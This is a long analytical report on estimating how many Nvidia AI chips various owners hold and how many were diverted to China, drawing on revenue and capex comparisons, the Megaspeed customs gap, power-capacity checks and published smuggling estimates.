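**Oracle's** capex, by contrast, understates how many chips it buys. Oracle leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment, so a dollar of its capex buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Epoch AI raised Oracle's share from the 6 percent that capex alone would suggest to 7 or 8 percent.

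A 7 to 8 percent share of Nvidia's data-center revenue may still be too low for Oracle. It would mean Oracle spent $13.6 billion to $15.5 billion with Nvidia, or 39 to 44 percent of its capex, and a company that spends nearly all its capex on equipment could plausibly have spent more. If Oracle spent 60 percent of its capex with Nvidia, its share would be about 11 percent.

Epoch AI checks its estimate against Oracle's largest project of 2025, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. By September the site had about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e, roughly half of what Epoch estimates Oracle had bought that year. Epoch finds this plausible because Oracle has other AI customers, but a larger total would be plausible for the same reason.

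Abilene also shows why an inspector should be careful with reported prices. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site, or $100,000 per chip. Racks with networking cost less than $50,000 per chip, so the chips should have cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may have included other equipment or a later expansion.

### Spending and sales in 2026

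Both sides of the comparison have since grown sharply. On its August 2026 results call, Nvidia said it expected capex by the top five hyperscalers to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 (transcript, *NVIDIA Corporation*). Nvidia's data-center revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $271.8 billion, already 40 percent more than in all of fiscal 2026. In the third quarter, which ended on 25 October, data-center revenue was $107.6 billion. Of that, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from all others, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

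Under the newer classification, Hyperscale revenue for the three quarters is about $152.5 billion. If Nvidia reaches the $130 billion in total revenue it forecasts for the next quarter, and the customer mix stays the same, Hyperscale revenue for the year will be about $220 billion, or 28 percent of the hyperscalers' expected capex. This is lower than the 2025 ratios for Microsoft and Meta, as expected for a group that includes Google and Amazon.

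But a ratio of 26 or 30 percent would have looked just as reasonable. Each percentage point is $8 billion, enough for about 160,000 Blackwells (400,000 H100e) if 80 percent of it paid for compute. As budgets grow, the same uncertainty about the chip share corresponds to more unaccounted-for chips.

The conversion from dollars to chips will also soon become less certain. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia began shipping its Rubin systems in the October quarter but gave no shipment count or average price. Occasional statements about unit counts help more than capex figures. Nvidia said in May, for example, that Amazon's cloud division would add more than a million Blackwell and Rubin chips, starting in 2026. That is still a plan, and an inspector would need delivery records.

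### What breaks the match between sales and spending

Even if a company published its exact chip spending, the figure would not match Nvidia's sales to it for the same year, partly because their fiscal years end at different times. Nvidia's ends in late January, Microsoft's in June and Oracle's in May. Analysts can rebuild calendar years from quarterly reports, but Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 includes January 2026 instead of January 2025, and because sales grew between those months, its total is about $9 billion, or 5 percent, higher than the total for calendar 2025.

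**Delivery lags** have a larger effect. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server maker. The server maker then builds the server and ships it to the buyer, who may need weeks or months to install it. If every chip reached its final owner one quarter after Nvidia recorded the sale, owners would have received $167.0 billion of Nvidia's products in fiscal 2026, compared with the $193.7 billion Nvidia recorded in revenue. An inspector who ignored the lag would overestimate deliveries by 16 percent and might conclude that buyers were hiding the difference. The lag can also change. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, took about a quarter to put new chips to work in early 2025 but five weeks by the end of that year.

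Prepayments have the opposite effect. If a cloud company pays a deposit in December for chips that arrive in March, the payment may count toward its cash capex for one year while Nvidia records the sale in the next. An inspector who used cash capex would then expect to find chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered.

When a company buys chips through a server maker, its capex includes the price of the whole server, so dividing that capex by Nvidia's price per chip would overstate the number of chips. Epoch AI avoids this error by starting from Nvidia's revenue, but an analyst who started from capex would have to subtract the extra costs.

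Leases and shared ownership make it harder to determine who owns which chips. Microsoft rents some computing power from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again, and Meta has signed contracts with Google and CoreWeave. The chips belong to the company that first rents them out and normally appear in its capex. Some long leases are also included in the customer's reported capex, so adding the two companies' capex together would count the same chips twice.

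Outside investors own part of one of the two large data centers of xAI, an AI developer now part of SpaceX, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI informally assigns such sites to the technology company and warns against using its figures as a guide to legal ownership. A treaty register would need to assign them formally, because an owner might otherwise leave out chips by saying they belonged to its partner.

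Nvidia rents back chips for its cloud service, reportedly from Oracle and smaller cloud companies. These chips are already in those companies' accounts, so an analyst who listed Nvidia as a separate owner would count them twice.

Nvidia also guarantees financing for companies that build data centers with its chips, and these guarantees reached $118 billion in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else doesn't, so it doesn't count as spending in this comparison. But guarantees make a small company's own resources a poor guide to how many chips it can buy.

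Finally, neither Nvidia's revenue nor its customers' capex includes chips it has not yet sold. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30 percent of a quarter's sales. An agreement that capped physical stocks would have to count any finished chips in that inventory.

### Who owns the rest?

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the AI computing power in Epoch AI's ownership data in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their share of Nvidia's chips alone is lower, about 60 percent, because the total also includes Google's and Amazon's own chips. There is enough public information to estimate the holdings of three other owners.

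| Owner | Computing power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 781,000 H100e in use, end of 2025 | Chip counts and power capacity in its filings and results |
| xAI | 550,000 H100e, end of 2025 | Capacity of its two large data centers in the Memphis area |
| Tesla | 120,000 H100e, September 2025 | Investor presentation |

The evidence can be much better when a company publishes physical quantities, as CoreWeave did. It disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity in 2024, ending the year with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts. The 2024 additions average 1,472 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the surrounding equipment. During 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated the mix of chip models from Nvidia's sales, divided the new capacity by the power each model needs, and concluded that CoreWeave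 had added about 247,000 chips.

Two checks that don't use capex support the result, though both depend on assumptions. At typical rental prices and 80 percent utilization, the estimated chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. If CoreWeave had the same ratio of computing power to electrical power as Abilene, it would have 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below the estimate. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for CoreWeave is 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, far narrower in proportion than the range for Meta's purchases above.

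The hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave account for all but roughly a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold, and Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of the rest. Nvidia chips make up more than half of Epoch AI's sales total of 20 million H100e, so the unexplained remainder is more than 2.5 million H100e. That is over 25 times the size of the data center that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide.

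Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, known as neoclouds, may own most of the residual. There are at least dozens, including Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that comparison holds for computing power, those 15 together own less than about 800,000 H100e, and most of the residual must belong to still smaller companies, to neoclouds in other regions, or to other kinds of owner.

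Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which aim to give a country its own computing capacity, made up 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion. Governments usually promote these projects, but companies own the hardware. Many of those companies are also neoclouds, so adding the two groups together would count their chips twice. Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations of these customers. Private companies, universities and government laboratories also hold chips, and many of them publish no accounts that would show how many.

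The residual also contains most of the chips that smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI assumes that none of the sales it assigns to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were diverted, because most smuggled chips appear to pass through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. The assumption is sensible, but it puts lawful owners who publish little in the same category as illegal buyers, and subtraction can't separate them.

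The category is also growing fast. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's revenue from customers outside Hyperscale grew 31 percent on the previous quarter, while Hyperscale grew 12 percent. Revenue from AI cloud companies more than tripled in a year, and sovereign revenue rose by more than 80 percent. Estrada quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as saying that customers other than hyperscalers will make up roughly half of the data-center business. This group is larger than the residual because it includes CoreWeave and other known owners. If 80 percent of its $47.5 billion of purchases in the October quarter went on compute, that would pay for about 960,000 Blackwells. But much of the $47.5 billion came from companies whose spending outsiders can't check.

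### How many chips can analysts locate?

Chips with a known owner may still be abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't break down holdings by country. To locate chips, researchers look for data centers in company announcements, permits, news reports and satellite images.

Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that their public dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI now tracks many of the largest AI data centers individually, but it said in early 2026 that these still held a minority of the world's AI computing power. Named owners could account for more than 70 percent of that power, while researchers could place less than half of it in known buildings.

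Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index* (2026) instead counts Nvidia's data-center chips by owner or operator, without counting rented chips again under the tenant's name. It separates chips already deployed from those being installed or only announced. Chips can be announced years before they arrive, so an inspector who included announced chips would count more than Nvidia had sold.

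Nvidia probably knows more about these sites than any outsider. In the May 2026 call, it said that its partners had more than 80 data centers above 10 megawatts, nearly double the number a year earlier, and that its AI infrastructure was in use in nearly 40 countries. At Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 8,600 H100e, close to the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. A list of those data centers, with their owners and chip counts, would let an inspector subtract many chips from the residual. Nvidia published only the number of sites, which excludes the smaller ones, where hidden chips would be hardest to find.

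## Has comparing one buyer's purchases with its inventory revealed missing chips?

The best-documented comparison of one company's purchases with its inventory found a gap. Customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but in late 2025 Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it didn't publish a count. No public evidence shows that the other roughly 50,000 chips went to China.

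### The Megaspeed count

| Line | Chips | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs data |
| Accounted for in late 2025 | about 86,000 | Nvidia's audit |
| Unaccounted for | about 50,000 | Difference between the two |

Bloomberg compiled the import figure. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's report, puts the chips' value at $4.6 billion or more and says that over half were Blackwells. Megaspeed may have bought more chips than this, because the data cover only two countries. It also planned to install 85 racks of Blackwell servers in Bangkok in April 2025, which would add 6,120 chips at 72 per rack.

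Accounts of the 86,000 differ. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and failed to find about 50,000 chips in the data centers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, writes instead that Nvidia gave US officials a sales count that left out 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners.

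Both could be right, because if Nvidia's list contained only 86,000 chips, its staff could have found every chip on it without looking for the rest. That would explain why, according to Stanciuc, Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. The customs data exposed the gap because they came from neither the buyer nor the vendor.

### Converting servers into chips

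Megaspeed bought servers and racks, so an analyst counting its chips has to know how many each one held. The analyst can test this conversion using the company's internal records, which Reuters reviewed. The table uses the largest hardware orders in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Its chip counts are based on an assumed eight chips in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each module of GB300s, a Blackwell product that Nvidia sells in racks.

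| Order | Units | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, $804 million | 249 | 17,928 | $44,800 |
| H100, $578 million | 2,362 | 18,896 | $30,600 |
| H100, $265 million | 1,088 | 8,704 | $30,400 |
| H200, $547 million | 2,248 | 17,984 | $30,400 |
| H200, $199 million | 818 | 6,544 | $30,400 |
| Total, $2.39 billion | | about 70,000 | $34,200 |

The prices support the assumptions. A GB300 module cost $3.2 million, the same price SemiAnalysis reports for a 72-chip rack. The average of $34,200 per chip is also within about 1 percent of the customs average of $33,800 ($4.6 billion divided by 136,000).

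Megaspeed's July order for GB300s from Aivres, the California server maker, matches the customs data even more closely. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is 98 percent of the number ordered, at almost exactly the same price per chip, so the shipment was probably that order. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June.

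The word "module" could easily mislead an analyst. The records also list an agreement with an Alibaba subsidiary for 2,248 "computing modules". One of the orders includes the same number of H200 servers, so those modules probably held eight chips each. An analyst who assumed eight chips per module in the GB300 order would count 1,992 chips instead of 17,928.

Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had fulfilled, so the orders help to check the conversion but can't replace the customs data as a count of deliveries. Culper Research, an investment firm, also found $4.6 billion of imports in trade records, but this supports Bloomberg's figure less than it seems to. Culper's total covers only Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, from December 2024 to January 2026. Bloomberg's covers more countries and a longer period that began earlier, so the two should not be equal. Culper's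 total may include other products, or Bloomberg's may miss some shipments.

### What could explain the missing 50,000?

Timing could explain part of the gap. The import total runs through November 2025, when the 17,544 GB300s arrived and Nvidia reported the results of its checks. If the checks were too early to include those GB300s, about 32,500 chips would still be missing.

The other chips could have been in storage. Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that customers often kept computers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center.

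Nvidia's later statements fit this explanation. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Grunewald reports that Huang has since said Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. If "substantially" all meant 98 percent of 136,000, about 2,700 chips would still be missing.

Other evidence casts doubt on Nvidia's count. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg about the discrepancy. Megaspeed might have moved its servers out before the reporters called, or another company might have rented the space on Megaspeed's behalf. An inspector could settle the question with the dates of Nvidia's visits and the serial numbers it recorded.

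Huang also testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. According to The Korea Times, he said Nvidia came to suspect that the firm did not want every box examined, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put it on the no-sale list in June 2025. Nvidia could still have counted everything in a later audit. But Huang said Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips. If Nvidia had seen every chip, it should be able to rule out smuggling for the hardware it counted.

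Power capacity is another check. CoreWeave's 2024 expansion implies an average of 1,472 watts per chip. At that rate, 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, and Blackwells need more than the average. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site that belongs to Bridge Data Centres. That was enough for about 46,000 chips at the same average. A May 2025 agreement with another Malaysian operator covered 96 megawatts.

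Together these two sites fall short of 200 megawatts, but Megaspeed had other leases in Malaysia and projects in Indonesia and Thailand. Chips still in boxes also use no electricity. The power figures therefore support the suspicion that Megaspeed was not running all the chips it had imported, but they don't show that any chips had left the region.

Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). To show whether chips are missing, the census would have to start from the customs total, because counting the chips Megaspeed still had would only confirm that those chips existed.

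### Who paid for the chips?

Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, so someone else must have financed its billions of dollars of purchases. Culper Research used company filings to explain much of this financing. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain from bad news, but others can check the filings.

Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Almost all the growth came from $2.9 billion of "refundable deposits received" from a source not named in the accounts. Megaspeed had passed on about the same amount to its subsidiaries. The deposits would have covered 63 percent of the $4.6 billion of imports.

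Culper believes the money came from Alibaba, through its Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. By March 2025 Apex had prepaid $4.1 billion and owed Alibaba $4.2 billion in loans. Reuters separately reported that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity, according to AsiaOne.

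Megaspeed's internal records also link Apex to the deposits. Two entries from March 2025 list $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Together with the $2.9 billion already on the balance sheet, they would total $6.5 billion, far more than Apex's prepayments to all its suppliers that month. Some of the entries probably describe the same money, or payments Apex had not yet made.

These financing details matter for deciding whose chips they are, though they don't show where any chip is. Nvidia had said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. This could be true even if Alibaba financed most of the purchases, because paying a deposit or holding a claim on collateral doesn't make a company a shareholder. Grunewald writes that the arrangement looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. If an agreement assigned chips to their owner's home country, inspectors would need a rule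 for this kind of financing.

### Where the inquiries stood in December 2026

US prosecutors are criminally investigating Megaspeed, but nobody had filed charges by 5 December, according to The Business Times' *Everything Nvidia and Jensen Huang have said about Megaspeed* (2026). Federal agents inspected the firm in person in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, its former head, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead from the Commerce Department, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

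On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them US technology. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says the company never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

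Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed. Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent hardware it had imported on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That inquiry could fill the largest gap in the public evidence, because import records don't show whether goods later left the country.

Filings with Chinese regulators place Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data center tied to Megaspeed's founder, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026). The filings strengthen the suspicion that people around the firm had access to smuggled chips, but they do not show that the servers came from Megaspeed's stock. An investigator could establish that only by matching serial numbers in Shanghai with those on Megaspeed's purchases.

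Huang has admitted that smugglers took computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

### Could the buyer have used what it bought?

An investigator without access to the buyer's buildings can also test a purchase by checking whether the buyer had enough electricity to run the chips. The most striking example involves Supermicro, whose co-founder was charged by US prosecutors in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. Epoch AI writes that prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. The size of the purchases does not prove these accusations.

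According to press reports that Grunewald cites, a Bangkok firm called OBON received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Grunewald writes that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, while all of Thailand had a few hundred.

The prices Megaspeed paid can be used to check this estimate.

| Step | If all were eight-chip H100 or H200 servers | If all were 72-chip Blackwell racks |
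|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $244,000 | $3.23 million |
| Units for $2.5 billion | 10,250 | 774 |
| Chips | 82,000 | 55,700 |
| Power needed | 121 megawatts | 161 megawatts |

The first column uses CoreWeave's power per chip and the second uses the ratio at Oracle's Abilene campus. The estimate holds for either product, so an investigator would not need to know which one OBON bought. If Thailand had 300 megawatts of capacity, OBON would have needed 40 to 54 percent of it. Other companies were already using much of that capacity.

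The calculation makes it very unlikely that OBON was running all the servers in Thailand, but it can't show where they went. The firm could have stored them, resold them to a lawful buyer or planned to install them in a new building. The calculation is still useful because a seller can do it before shipping anything, and can refuse the order if the buyer can't name a site with enough power.

Nvidia says it already asks such questions. Huang testified that the company's vetting of Megaspeed covered its engineering ability, financing, customers and "land, power and shell" (the sites, electricity and buildings for its data centers). Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a partner in November 2023, and six weeks later the firm ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The vetting must therefore have relied heavily on promises from customers and lenders. An inspector would have to repeat the test after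 delivery, when it is possible to check whether the buildings exist.

### When the customer's name hides the real buyer

A sale can be recorded correctly but under a misleading customer name, as purchases from TSMC show. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, although TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and the US government added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

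Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to order chip dies from TSMC. Government officials had told the think tank that TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million chips, or about 750,000 H100e, before assembly losses. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2025 output at 530,000 H100e.

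TSMC earned revenue from these orders and knew how many dies it had delivered, so an auditor who compared its invoices with its shipments would have found no gap. The country recorded for the revenue could also have been correct, because TSMC assigns revenue mainly by the location of the customer's headquarters and Sophgo is a Chinese company. If the allegation is correct, the records misidentified the company that would use the dies.

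Comparing purchases by Sophgo, the named customer, with its inventory could have exposed the problem. Sophgo would have had to show the dies, or the products it had made from them and who bought them. A company with few products of its own would struggle to account for hundreds of thousands of advanced processor dies. Instead, the problem was discovered by examining a Huawei chip, after Huawei had already obtained the dies.

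### Why one buyer is easier to check than a country

The Megaspeed check started from a count of deliveries, so it did not need an estimated price per chip. Mistakes are still possible, for example because "module" has two meanings, but product names and prices usually reveal such mistakes.

A gap in one buyer's inventory also has far fewer innocent explanations than the worldwide residual, which could belong to any number of lawful companies. Megaspeed was the named importer of 136,000 chips, so when 50,000 could not be accounted for, US officials knew which company to ask and which buildings to visit.

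The gap of 50,000 chips was also large compared with Megaspeed's purchases. It was 37 percent of the company's imports, but only 0.7 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025. A worldwide comparison would not have revealed the gap, because Epoch AI's model differs from Nvidia's total by 160,000 chips, more than three times as many.

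These checks depend on records that cover every border a chip might cross. Gao and Hawkins reported that in March 2025, when Singapore was investigating servers shipped to Malaysia, a Singaporean minister said the authorities did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there. Public trade data also miss shipments whose descriptions don't identify the chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that the available documents explicitly named, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated diversion.

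Someone also has to choose which buyers to check. Megaspeed was easy to notice because it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If 100 companies had each bought 1,360 of the 136,000 chips instead, an inspector would have needed a delivery count for each company and access to its sites.

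## How many chips do published estimates say were diverted to China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled AI chips in China, so every published figure is an estimate. Epoch AI's estimate, the most detailed, is about 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI and the researchers whose work it used started from criminal cases and press reports, not from Nvidia's revenue. Two investment firms have claimed that a fifth or more of that revenue depends on China, but their figures include much more than smuggled chips.

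### From hundreds of chips to 140,000

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published in October 2023 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early guess that hundreds, or plausibly low thousands, of controlled chips would enter China that year. It was based on little evidence, mainly reports of small underground markets in Shenzhen and a social-media video of someone with four H100s.

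The guess may still have been right for 2023. Gregory Allen later told a House committee that no public evidence showed large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources said large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. For later years, CNAS expected that smugglers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, but its next estimate was well above that range.

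*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips diverted to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle total, and the 90 percent interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5 percent of totals.

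CNAS simulated two ways of getting chips into China. In one, shell companies in other countries buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip makers, and send some of them to China. The inputs include the number of these front companies and the size of their orders, which CNAS took from press reports where it could. CNAS describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases, not a sum of confirmed ones.

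CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock offered an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

The listings are weak support for the figure of 140,000. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and chips that had already been sold would not appear. CNAS itself calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable.

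If CNAS's median estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for training AI in 2024. CNAS's range for that share is 1 to 40 percent, so smuggling could have been a minor source of China's computing power or one of its main sources.

### Adding 2025

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extends the estimate through 2025. It counts each of the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as one H100e and adds 312,000 H100e from its own simulation of 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e.

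Counting every chip diverted in 2024 as one H100e overstates that year's total, because CNAS's simulation included A100s, an older model equal to about 0.3 H100e each. Epoch AI converts CNAS's chips to 103,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 depended heavily on one news story. Its simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. After the indictment, ChinaTalk raised its lower limit for the amount smuggled, and the median rose by 30 percent.

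ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e for the two years combined. This range is somewhat too wide because its ends are the sums of the yearly lower and upper ends. Adding them would be correct only if the errors in the two years always moved together. They probably do to some extent, since a researcher who misjudges smugglers in one year is likely to misjudge them in the next.

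ChinaTalk puts all the computing power that China can use, including domestic chips and chips rented abroad, at about 2.8 million H100e. A colleague's separate estimate, based on what Chinese AI models would need, came to nearly the same total. This agreement gives only limited support to the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips make up only 16 percent of the total. If the smuggled amount were twice as large, the total would be about 3.3 million H100e, still well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

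### Epoch AI's list of alleged cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways, from chips that left legitimate sellers and from chips on sale there. The two estimates should in principle agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and reach a buyer.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative reporting. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips (111,000 H100e) make up about 90 percent of the H100e total. The other cases range from 10,000 chips linked to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty, to six chips handled by a college student.

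Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers arrived, and allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It also applies a discount, with a median of 20 percent, for inaccurate reporting in general.

Finally, it scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected:

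Smuggled computing power = alleged computing power × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The median for this route is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25 percent, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e remain after the discounts. The 130,000 figure is approximate because medians in a simulation don't multiply exactly.

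The table shows how the total changes with the detection rate, both for those 130,000 H100e and for the whole list taken at face value.

| Detection rate | 130,000 H100e reached China | All 282,000 H100e reached China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 | 353,000 |

The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for the rate, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Raising the rate from 10 to 80 percent cuts the estimated total to one-eighth. The difference between the two intervals mainly affects the low end of the total.

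### Where the detection rate comes from

No one has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its estimate of the detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct earlier shipments from records. That is a good reason to expect a higher detection rate than for drugs, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 20 percent or 60 percent.

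Using a single detection rate for all cases is also a problem, because a $2.5 billion scheme is probably much easier to notice than a $2 million one. Two very large cases account for most of the listed total. If investigators have already found every scheme of that size, dividing those two cases by 25 percent adds the equivalent of six more schemes that never existed.

Epoch AI's estimate could also be too low. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the US government's hold on shipments to the buyer and the public indictment, so other large cases may be under investigation now. Another case has surfaced since Epoch AI published. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information* that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The report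 relied on two people who know her, and Epoch AI may have already counted some of these chips.

If the claim is accurate, this one network handled more chips than Epoch AI's whole list. An analyst who kept the detection rate at 25 percent would add 960,000 chips to the estimate, rather than just the network's 240,000. Raising the rate as well would be more sensible, because finding such a large network suggests that less remains hidden than the analyst had assumed.

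Documents that name the chips show far less diversion than indictments and informants' accounts do. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $31,000 per chip, that is about 430 chips.

### The resale market

The other route starts inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and vendors can look for customers fairly openly. In mid-2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

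Epoch AI turns this reporting into a total as follows:

Smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips sold through vendors

For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, both ranges taken from CNAS. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors, since some companies arrange their own smuggling. The geometric means of the two ranges are 75 vendors and about 1,560 chips each, which gives 117,000 chips, or about 143,000 after adding those that bypass vendors.

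Before that last adjustment, the extremes range from fewer than 8,000 chips (38 vendors selling 204 each) to 1.8 million (150 vendors selling 12,000 each). The simulation seldom combines two extreme values, but the wide ranges create a small chance of very high totals.

The result also depends on how closely one vendor's sales follow another's. If each vendor's sales varied independently, high and low values would cancel out and the total would look much more certain than it is. If all vendors always sold the same number, one wrong guess would affect the entire total. Epoch AI assumed something in between, with part of the variation affecting the whole market and the rest specific to each vendor.

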